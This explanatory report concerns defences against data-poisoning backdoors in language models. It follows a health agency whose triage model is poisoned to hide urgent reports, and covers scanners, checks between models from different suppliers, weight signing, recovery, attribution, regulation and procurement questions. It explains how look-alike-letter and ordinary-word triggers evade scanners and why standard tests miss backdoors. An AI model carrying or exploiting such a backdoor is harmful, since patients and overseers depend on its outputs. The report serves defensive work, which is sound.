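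Braun and colleagues ran four scanners on 100 clean requests and on 100 requests with each trigger. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the requests with look-alike letters, 4% to 6% of those with ordinary-word triggers, and none of the clean ones. The other three scanners flagged almost nothing. Two of them look for prompt injection and jailbreaks, which a request for a picture of something "cool" doesn't contain. The third looks for invisible characters, so it misses visible look-alike letters such as the omicron.

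Even the 70% was partly luck, because the detector was built to find nonsense and the swapped letters resembled it. The lack of false positives in 100 clean requests is also weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 30 false alarms a day among the agency's 1,000 reports. The rate might be higher still for clinical reports, which are full of abbreviations and drug names.

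Triggers that use look-alike letters are simpler to disable, because software can replace those letters with standard ones before the model receives the text, without having to detect the trigger. No similar method works in general for ordinary words, because the software would have to know which ones to remove. The agency can replace the clinics' names only because it already suspects them.

Text scanners also miss triggers in pictures. Braun and colleagues gave one poisoned model 300 pictures of the attacker's symbol, with no trigger in the text, and it produced the attacker's message in 84% of cases. Input screening may be worth running if it costs little, but the agency shouldn't rely on it.

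### Having models from different suppliers check each other

The agency could have a second model from a different supplier check the first one's work, and require the two to agree before it treats a report as routine. A backdoor in only one model could then no longer hide an urgent report, so the risk would depend on how likely both models are to have one.

Suppose each model has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both models are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But part of the risk may have a common cause, such as the same poisoned web pages in both developers' training data. If p is the risk for each model and β is the share of it that has a common cause, the joint risk is about

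βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1% and β = 30%, the joint risk is 0.3% + 0.005%, or about 0.3%, which is 30 times the figure for independent risks. Both inputs are invented, but even a small common cause makes a large difference. A β of only 1% doubles the joint risk from 0.01% to 0.02%. A third supplier barely helps, because the pages that compromise two models would probably compromise the third.

Poisoning from a common cause is also more dangerous because it gives both models the same trigger. Models poisoned by unrelated attackers would have different triggers and would rarely fail on the same report.

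The agency could easily create a common cause itself by fine-tuning both models on the same 20,000 notes, which would put the contractor's poison in both. It should fine-tune the second model only on its own 18,000 notes, for the same reason that it would keep the contractor's notes in separate parts when training models to vote.

#### Independently written programs

Engineers tried a similar idea with ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the result most of the programs give. The method's predicted reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

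Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

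Some pairs were far worse than that. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed together about twice, but both failed together 325 times.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Several students had made the same mistakes in geometry, such as forgetting that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which had already been through an earlier experiment. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

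*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several suppliers. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, when 115 were expected. The most common error was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Programs by different agents often failed on exactly the same cases.

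Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried every combination. Much of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. But when two programs in a group made the same mistake, the group's result was wrong too.

#### Shared errors in language models

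Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

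One model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A buyer could run a similar comparison to check whether two supposedly separate models have a common origin.

The problem persists in recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

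n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three models, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4.

Buying from a different supplier is therefore not enough. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it replaced. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that suppliers train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models, so a mixed group of models is still exposed to poison in the shared text. It recommends measuring how correlated the models' failures are, and repeating the measurement after every update. Some combinations do much better than others. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading commercial model with a smaller open-weight one, the average correlation was only 0.07.

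These studies measured ordinary errors, so they can't supply a value for β. Models may make the same mistake because a question is hard, and two developers may filter the same poisoned page differently. Highly correlated errors suggest that models learned from similar material, but they don't measure how likely the models are to share a backdoor.

Nobody can measure that joint risk directly either. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent pairs of models, all reliably found to be free of a shared backdoor, and there are nowhere near enough suppliers for that. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes a similar objection to N-version programming, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low.

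The best checker for the agency may be a simple classifier that it could train on its own notes. If the agency trains the classifier from scratch, poisoned web pages cannot affect it. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time, and a person reads every report that the main model marks "routine" and the classifier marks "urgent". If one in ten of the 1,000 daily reports is urgent, that person would read about 90 false alarms a day, which would take three hours. The classifier would catch about 54 of the 60 urgent reports a month that the backdoor would otherwise hide.

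Sending disagreements to a person can work better than taking a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it.

### Checking the weights when the model loads

All these measures assume that the agency is running the model it tested. An intruder, or an employee with access to the server, could replace the file later. The agency can guard against this as follows:

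1. After testing the model, staff compute a hash of every file it uses, including the weights, the settings and any adapters.
2. An authorised person signs the list of hashes with a private key stored somewhere other than the server.
3. Each time the model starts, the loading software uses the matching public key to verify the signature, then recomputes the hashes.
4. If anything differs, the software refuses to load the model.

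The signature is necessary because someone who can replace the weights can probably also replace a list of hashes stored next to them, but can't sign the new list without the private key. The agency also needs a list of withdrawn versions, since an intruder could otherwise reinstall an old model whose signature is still valid. A modern server can hash an 8-billion-parameter model, which usually takes up about 16 gigabytes, in about a minute.

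A developer can sign a public release in the same way. A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. Like a matching checksum, it is no evidence that the training data was clean, because any backdoor learned from that data is already in the weights when the developer signs them. The same applies to the agency's signature on a model fine-tuned with the contractor's notes.

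Signing also can't stop someone who has stolen the key or can alter the loading software. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls and tamper-proof logs for AI infrastructure, which would make either attack harder to carry out and to hide. The logs should record the model's hash with every label, to show which version sorted each report.

### Recovering after a backdoor has been triggered

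Suppose the agency has used the model for six months when a nurse asks why nobody has followed up an urgent report from one of the contractor's clinics. Staff find that the model labeled it "routine". When they replace the clinic's name with another, the label changes to "urgent". The same thing happens with 20 more reports.

Operators should withdraw the model at once, without waiting to find out who was responsible. They should add its hash to the list of withdrawn versions so that no server can load it from a backup. They should also keep copies of the model, its training data and its logs for the investigation.

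The agency still has 1,000 reports a day to sort. Reading them all would take 33 staff hours a day, or about five full-time staff. With fewer staff, it can start with the reports that the simple classifier marks "urgent" and all those from the contractor's clinics, which total about 200 and take just under seven hours to read. An earlier version of the model is a safe substitute only if the agency trained it without the poisoned notes. If the backdoor came from the original download, every version may have it.

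#### Finding the affected decisions

Over six months, the model has sorted about 180,000 reports. About 3,600 came from the contractor's clinics, and roughly 360 of those were urgent. Staff can reread all 3,600 in 120 hours, starting with the most recent, because prompt action is most likely to help those patients. They should also read a few hundred "routine" reports from other clinics in case the backdoor has a second trigger.

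Without knowing the trigger, they would have to suspect every "routine" label and reread about 162,000 reports, which would take 5,400 hours. They could shorten the work by running the reports through the simple classifier and reading only those it marks "urgent", but they would miss about a tenth of the urgent reports hidden among them.

Wrong labels may also have spread to other systems. The agency may have used them to compare clinics' safety records or to train another model, and if so, it has to correct those too. A software company with a poisoned coding model would have a harder job, because it would have to identify the code the model wrote and then search it for flaws that nobody had described.

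#### Tracing the training data

Staff who know the trigger can search the training notes for the clinics' names, then compare the labels with those in the agency's old copies. The agency's dataset records show who supplied each note and when. If staff know only that certain reports got the wrong label, they can try data attribution, which estimates how much each training sample contributed to a particular output.

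The most direct method is to retrain the model without one sample and see whether the output changes. Doing this for every note would take 20,000 training runs, so researchers use approximations. One common approach compares gradients. Let g_r be the change to the parameters that would most increase the log probability of the wrong label on an affected report, and let g_n be the change that training on a particular note calls for. If η is the learning rate, one training step on that note raises the log probability of the wrong label by about

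η × (g_r · g_n).

A positive result means the note pushed the model towards the wrong label. Staff can add up each note's values from several points in training and read the notes with the highest totals.

Retraining a model with one note left out at a time can fail badly at identifying the notes that planted a backdoor. Suppose 30 poisoned notes are enough to plant one, and the data contains 50. Removing any one of them leaves 49, so the backdoor still works and each note appears to have had no effect. Removing groups of notes is more informative. If the backdoor disappears when the agency leaves out all 2,000 of the contractor's notes, some of those notes were probably responsible. But if the 50 poisoned notes arrived in ten deliveries of five, leaving out one delivery would still leave 45, which is enough to plant the backdoor.

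Gradient scores avoid this problem because they don't require removing anything, but they are approximate. Clean notes about similar incidents can also have high scores. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples sometimes strengthen a backdoor, so a note that contributed to the backdoor may still be clean.

Attribution also starts from an output that somebody already knows is wrong, so it can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has noticed. The agency can't use attribution on the downloaded model's pretraining data because it doesn't have that data. The developer could try, but scoring trillions of tokens would take a lot of computation, and searching them for a known trigger phrase would take much less.

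Even a perfect attribution method would identify only the notes, not who changed them or whether the change was deliberate. The agency would need the contractor's editing records to find that out.

#### Retraining and returning to service

If the contractor's notes caused the backdoor, the agency can fine-tune the official release again with labels its own staff have checked. If the backdoor persists without the contractor's notes, it probably came from the download or from the agency's own notes. To find out which, the agency can fine-tune a different supplier's model on its own notes alone. If that model also mislabels the contractor's reports, the agency's notes are the likely source.

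If the backdoor came from the downloaded model, the agency should switch to another model and warn the original's developer, because everyone else who uses the original has the same backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to set up a centre where AI developers and national-security agencies could exchange such warnings.

The 360 urgent reports that the old model missed are a good test for its replacement if the agency keeps them out of the training data. If the new model marks all 360 as urgent, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar reports. Staff should still read the contractor's reports themselves for a while, because the poisoned notes may have included a trigger that has not yet appeared in a real report.

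*Scam2Prompt* points out that malicious text remains in existing datasets after its source disappears from the web, so later models can still learn from it. The agency should therefore remove the poisoned notes from every working copy of its dataset, keep one sealed copy as evidence, and add the notes' hashes to a blocklist and check it before each training run.

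## What standards, buyers and laws require

The health agency has so far chosen its own precautions. As of October 2026, the main official documents on data poisoning contain a lot of advice for it but impose few duties. None of those discussed here requires a supplier to show that a model has no backdoor.

The NSA's guidance on data security, quoted earlier, is advice. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency that co-wrote the guidance, only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks, which the US standards institute NIST publishes as AI 100-2, defines terms and describes defences but sets no requirements. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, does set requirements,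 but only for organisations that adopt it or sign a contract that includes it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but it doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | Who should act | Evidence | Would it reveal a backdoor that passes normal tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance (NSA) | Advice | Organisations that train or use AI | Hashes, signatures, records of origin, suppliers' certificates | No, but the records help to trace poison later |
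| AI 100-2 (NIST) | Reference work | Nobody in particular | None | No |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Voluntary standard | Developers, operators and data custodians | Audit trails, hashes, test results, recovery plans | Probably not |
| Article 15 (EU AI Act) | Law, not yet applicable | Providers of high-risk systems | Declared accuracy, measures against poisoning | Only if the provider chooses a test that can |

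### Advice from security agencies

The NSA calls removing malicious data from web-scale datasets "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe precise methods for now. A developer could therefore follow all of the guidance and still train on poisoned data.

The NSA's advice on telling poisoning from data drift could mislead a deployer. Drift is a slow change in a system's inputs, and it often lowers accuracy. The NSA suggests that a gradual decline is more likely to come from drift and an abrupt one from an attack, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of decline. If the contractor's backdoor hid both of the urgent reports that its clinics send each day, the agency's model would mislabel two more reports in every 1,000 than it would without the backdoor. It would do so from the first day, so a chart of its accuracy over time would be flat.

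The NSA's advice that people sign their changes to data is more useful. If the contractor followed it, the agency could see which employee had changed a label and when.

Hershkovitz also advises public agencies to require provenance and integrity controls when a dataset or model is first made, not only when it is ready to deploy. He recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when a model's output is plausible but unreliable. The health agency could run one by adding some wrong labels to a day's reports and checking whether the staff who act on the reports notice.

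### The European standard

techUK, a British trade association, says in its notice *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that EN 304 223 builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and US cybersecurity agencies. The standard is not law, but it has official standing because national standards bodies in Europe had to publish or endorse it, and withdraw any conflicting standard, by 30 September 2026.

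Following EN 304 223 does not prove compliance with the AI Act. EU law presumes that a provider complies with a law if it follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for that law. Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation linked to EN 304 223.

The standard assigns duties by role. Developers create or adapt models, system operators deploy them, and data custodians control the data. The health agency would be all three, because it fine-tunes a model, runs it and decides what happens to the case notes. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The requirements that matter most for backdoors are these:

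- Developers publish hashes of the model components they release.
- Developers document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it.
- Developers and operators rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use.
- Operators that choose a poorly documented model justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls.
- Developers and operators write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and for recovery.

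Several stronger measures are only recommended, including hiring independent security testers, being able to restore a known good version, and analysing logs for signs of poisoning. Recording the web address and download time of each item of public data is also only a recommendation, although AI News reported it as a requirement.

ETSI says developers need these records because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The records would help with an investigation once someone had noticed a problem, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor by themselves. Rerunning standard benchmarks wouldn't reveal one either, since Souly and colleagues' poisoned Pythia model would have passed them.

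The standard does not specify how many or what kinds of backdoors a test must be able to catch. It also requires developers to tell operators about any security threat they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. This requirement is less prominent but may be more useful to a buyer than the testing requirement. No developer can currently rule out a backdoor from web data, so a developer that takes the disclosure requirement seriously should state in writing that it cannot.

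ETSI (2026) has also published a method for continuous assessment, TS 104 008, because it considers one-off audits insufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. Continuous checks are an improvement for hosted models, which suppliers often update. But they help only if they can detect the backdoor, and repeatedly running the same test prompts will not reveal it if none of them contains the trigger.

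### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These include data poisoning and the manipulation of pre-trained components, which the article calls model poisoning.

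All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

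If the health agency is in the EU, whether its model counts as high-risk depends partly on how the provider describes its purpose. A model can be high-risk as a "safety component". According to the European Parliament and Council, this term should cover systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not those meant solely to improve efficiency or convenience. A model sold as a way to find patients in danger could qualify, while the same model sold as a way to speed up paperwork might not. A model can also be high-risk under the Act for other reasons, so a careful description would not necessarily avoid the duties.

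The agency may also owe these duties itself. ETSI notes that an organisation that adapts a model and puts it into service can be a provider under the Act, and that an operator can become one by changing a system. If the agency fine-tunes the model it downloaded, it could become responsible for a system whose pretraining data it has never seen.

#### What a provider would have to show

The European Commission's non-binding summary of Article 15 says the instructions for use must declare a system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Fraunhofer FOKUS's unofficial checklist, *Article 15*, suggests documenting the system's error rates and limits and testing it under difficult or imperfect conditions.

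A backdoored model could still have all these records in order, because rounding the provider's declared accuracy could hide a loss of 0.2 percentage points. Testing with misspelt or incomplete reports wouldn't help much to reveal the backdoor either, unless the reports contained the trigger.

A provider that took the words "prevent" and "detect" seriously could do far more, such as planting test backdoors and publishing how many its scanner found. The phrase "where appropriate" makes it arguable whether providers must do so. Technical standards could settle the question, but a guide to conformity assessment from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes itself as provisional advice until such standards are approved.

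The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written when the Act was still a proposal, notes that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, not just the model. This makes sense for backdoors, because having staff read every report from the contractor's clinics would protect patients better than any test the agency could run on the weights, even though it doesn't change the model.

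The amended Act lets the Commission limit specific duties in industries where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. A supplier of medical software, for example, might then have to show its evidence under medical-device rules instead, so a buyer should ask which rules the supplier is following.

### US policy and government buyers

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses data poisoning. The plan sets out the administration's policy, but suppliers' duties to the government come only from laws, regulations or contracts. ExecutiveGov writes that the plan "mandates" secure-by-design, robust and resilient systems for national security and other safety-critical uses, which is too strong if it suggests a duty on suppliers. Defence buyers should therefore look for enforceable duties in the current defence authorization act, the acquisition rules and the contract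 itself.

A government buyer can require suppliers to follow advice by making it a condition of purchase. Banerjee and Aarne think this could push suppliers to adopt good security practices without heavy regulation. It works only if suppliers can show that they meet the condition and the buyer can check that they do.

### Why the market may provide too little protection

Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity, which means freedom from secret or unauthorised changes, gets too little attention in information security, even though a backdoor scandal would also damage a company's reputation. Companies already work hard to keep systems available, because they immediately lose revenue and customers during an outage. Keeping models and data confidential is getting more attention.

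Suppose, as an invented example, that a better audit of the training data would reduce the chance of a serious backdoor by one percentage point, and that a backdoor, if it came to light, would cost the developer $50 million and its customers $1 billion. The audit would then be worth $500,000 to the developer and $10 million to the customers. A developer that counted only its own losses would not spend $2 million on the audit, even though its customers would gain five times that amount.

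Customers could offer to pay for an audit, but they can't tell an audited model from one whose developer only claims to have audited it. The argument is weaker for developers that use their own models to write their own software, since they would bear more of the damage from a backdoor.

### Four proposals from IAPS

Banerjee and Aarne, writing in early 2026, want the US government to fill this gap in four ways, each building on something that already existed.

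One proposal is for government-funded red teams to attack AI companies and find weaknesses before real enemies do. It is based on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which NSA staff used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US military networks and infrastructure. That exercise exposed serious weaknesses and contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command. Few people can both break into a well-defended network and poison a model, so intelligence agencies would try to reach the training systems, while private security companies would start with access and try to plant backdoors. One or two AI companies would volunteer for a pilot, and by the third year participation could be compulsory for developers with large federal contracts.

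Cost limits how realistic these exercises can be. An attack on a real training run could ruin a model and waste millions of dollars, so the teams would attack replicas. Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure that replicas are realistic enough. They also don't know how to test attacks on pretraining, because the poison has to survive every later stage of training. The exercises might therefore provide little evidence about poisoned web pages.

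Another problem is that the results would not help the health agency choose a supplier. They would be classified so that they don't become a guide for attackers, and participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. The government could publish each company's detection and false positive rates without describing the attacks, which would give buyers figures to compare.

**Voluntary NIST standards.** These would have three levels, defined by the attackers they are meant to stop:

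| Level | Attackers' people | Attackers' budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | About 100, for roughly a year | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | About 1,000, over several years | Up to about $1 billion |

The levels come from a framework by the research organisation RAND for preventing the theft of model weights. The SL5 Task Force was already developing standards for the highest level. The levels are better suited to stopping break-ins than poisoning through public data, where an attacker may not need to break into anything. A company could meet the highest level for its servers and still download 250 poisoned web pages. Banerjee and Aarne would include records of where data came from, but a standard also needs a test of whether the company's filters work.

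Banerjee and Aarne propose an information-sharing centre through which AI developers, cloud companies and security agencies would warn one another about attacks. The AI Action Plan had already called for such a centre under the Department of Homeland Security, but for critical infrastructure that uses AI, not for AI developers. Developers had their own agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but it did not include the government. Banerjee and Aarne also want explicit protection from competition law, because companies may otherwise hesitate to tell rivals how someone poisoned their data. Hospitals and local health agencies are not among the proposed members, so the centre would need a way to pass warnings on to them.

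Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government research agencies such as IARPA hire three programme managers, one each for detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that nobody fully trusts. The detection programme would continue the work of TrojAI, with one team planting backdoors and another searching for them. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest attracting specialists with an office near San Francisco and part-time posts of one or two days a week.

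This is the most important of the four because current tests are weak. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to secretly serve someone's interests in ways that auditors miss if they can only query the model. If the government made today's tests compulsory, suppliers would spend money on passing them and buyers might trust the results too much. It would be better to measure how many planted backdoors a test catches before requiring anyone to pass it.

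Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that poisoning attacks could become catastrophic only with much more capable AI, though it still favours starting the research now. This is a reason not to rush the most expensive defences against hostile states, but it is not a reason to delay defences against the contractor's employee, whose attack needs only a model that sorts reports.

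### Questions for the health agency's contracts

An organisation that downloads an open-weight model usually has no contract that lets it demand evidence from the developer. The health agency can look for published evidence, or buy the model through a company that will take responsibility for it. The agency already has a contract with the supplier of the case notes, so it can start by asking that supplier for evidence.

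A supplier could produce the evidence in this table today, if it has kept the records and is willing to share them.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *To the contractor:* Who wrote and labelled each note, and who has changed it since? | A signed edit history with names and dates | False entries in the first version |
| *To the contractor:* Can our staff compare the notes with the original records? | Access to the records for a random sample chosen by the agency | Notes outside the sample |
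| *To the model supplier:* Is this exactly the model you tested? | Signed hashes of the weights, settings and adapters, matching those in the test report | Any backdoor learned from the data |
| Where did the training data come from? | Sources and download dates for public data, and the names of any models that wrote training text | Whether any item is poisoned |
| How well do your filters work? | The number of poisoned samples planted and caught, and the share of clean data flagged | Poison unlike the planted samples |
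| Who can change the data or the filters? | Access lists, and logs showing that a second person approved each change | Two insiders working together |
| Have you scanned this version for backdoors? | The scanner's version, the payloads tested, and results on planted backdoors and clean models | Other triggers and payloads |
| Can an independent inspector examine the weights? | Written permission, or a scan on the supplier's premises | Whatever the inspector's tools miss |
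| Will you warn us before a hosted model changes? | Fixed version numbers, and time to test the new version before the old one disappears | Changes that the agency's tests miss |
| What will you do if you discover poison? | A deadline for telling customers, and a record of a recovery exercise | A backdoor that nobody discovers |

The agency should ask for numbers wherever it can. An inspector can check a claim such as "We planted 300 mislabelled notes, caught all 300 and wrongly flagged 2% of clean notes", whereas "We filter our data for malicious content" could describe almost anything.

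No supplier can yet answer the next set of questions, but each has a substitute that is worth asking.

| No supplier can yet answer | Why | Ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model free of backdoors? | No test covers every possible trigger and payload | Which backdoors did you test for, and how many did you miss? |
| What share of real attackers' backdoors would your scan find? | Nobody has a representative collection of real attacks | How many would it find if we planted some that hide urgent reports? |
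| Can you prove that 250 poisoned web pages did not change its answers? | The known proofs would require about 500 separately pretrained models | Can you search your training data for a phrase if we find a trigger? |
| You removed a backdoor from the weights. Is it completely gone? | Nobody can measure this without knowing every trigger | Can you give us a version trained without the poisoned data? |
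| How likely is it that this model and our second supplier's share a backdoor? | There are too few independent suppliers to measure it | Do the two models share a base model or sources of data? |

If a supplier simply answers yes to the first of these questions, the agency should trust its other answers less, because the supplier either has misunderstood the problem or is promising something it can't check.

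The contract should make the answers binding, so that a false one is a breach. A contract signed now that runs beyond December 2027 should also specify who will provide the Article 15 evidence if the law turns out to cover the system.

It should also specify who pays for the recovery. In the earlier example, not knowing the trigger added more than 5,000 hours of rereading. If the supplier had to pay for those hours, poor records would cost it much more, so it would have a financial reason to keep records that help identify a trigger.
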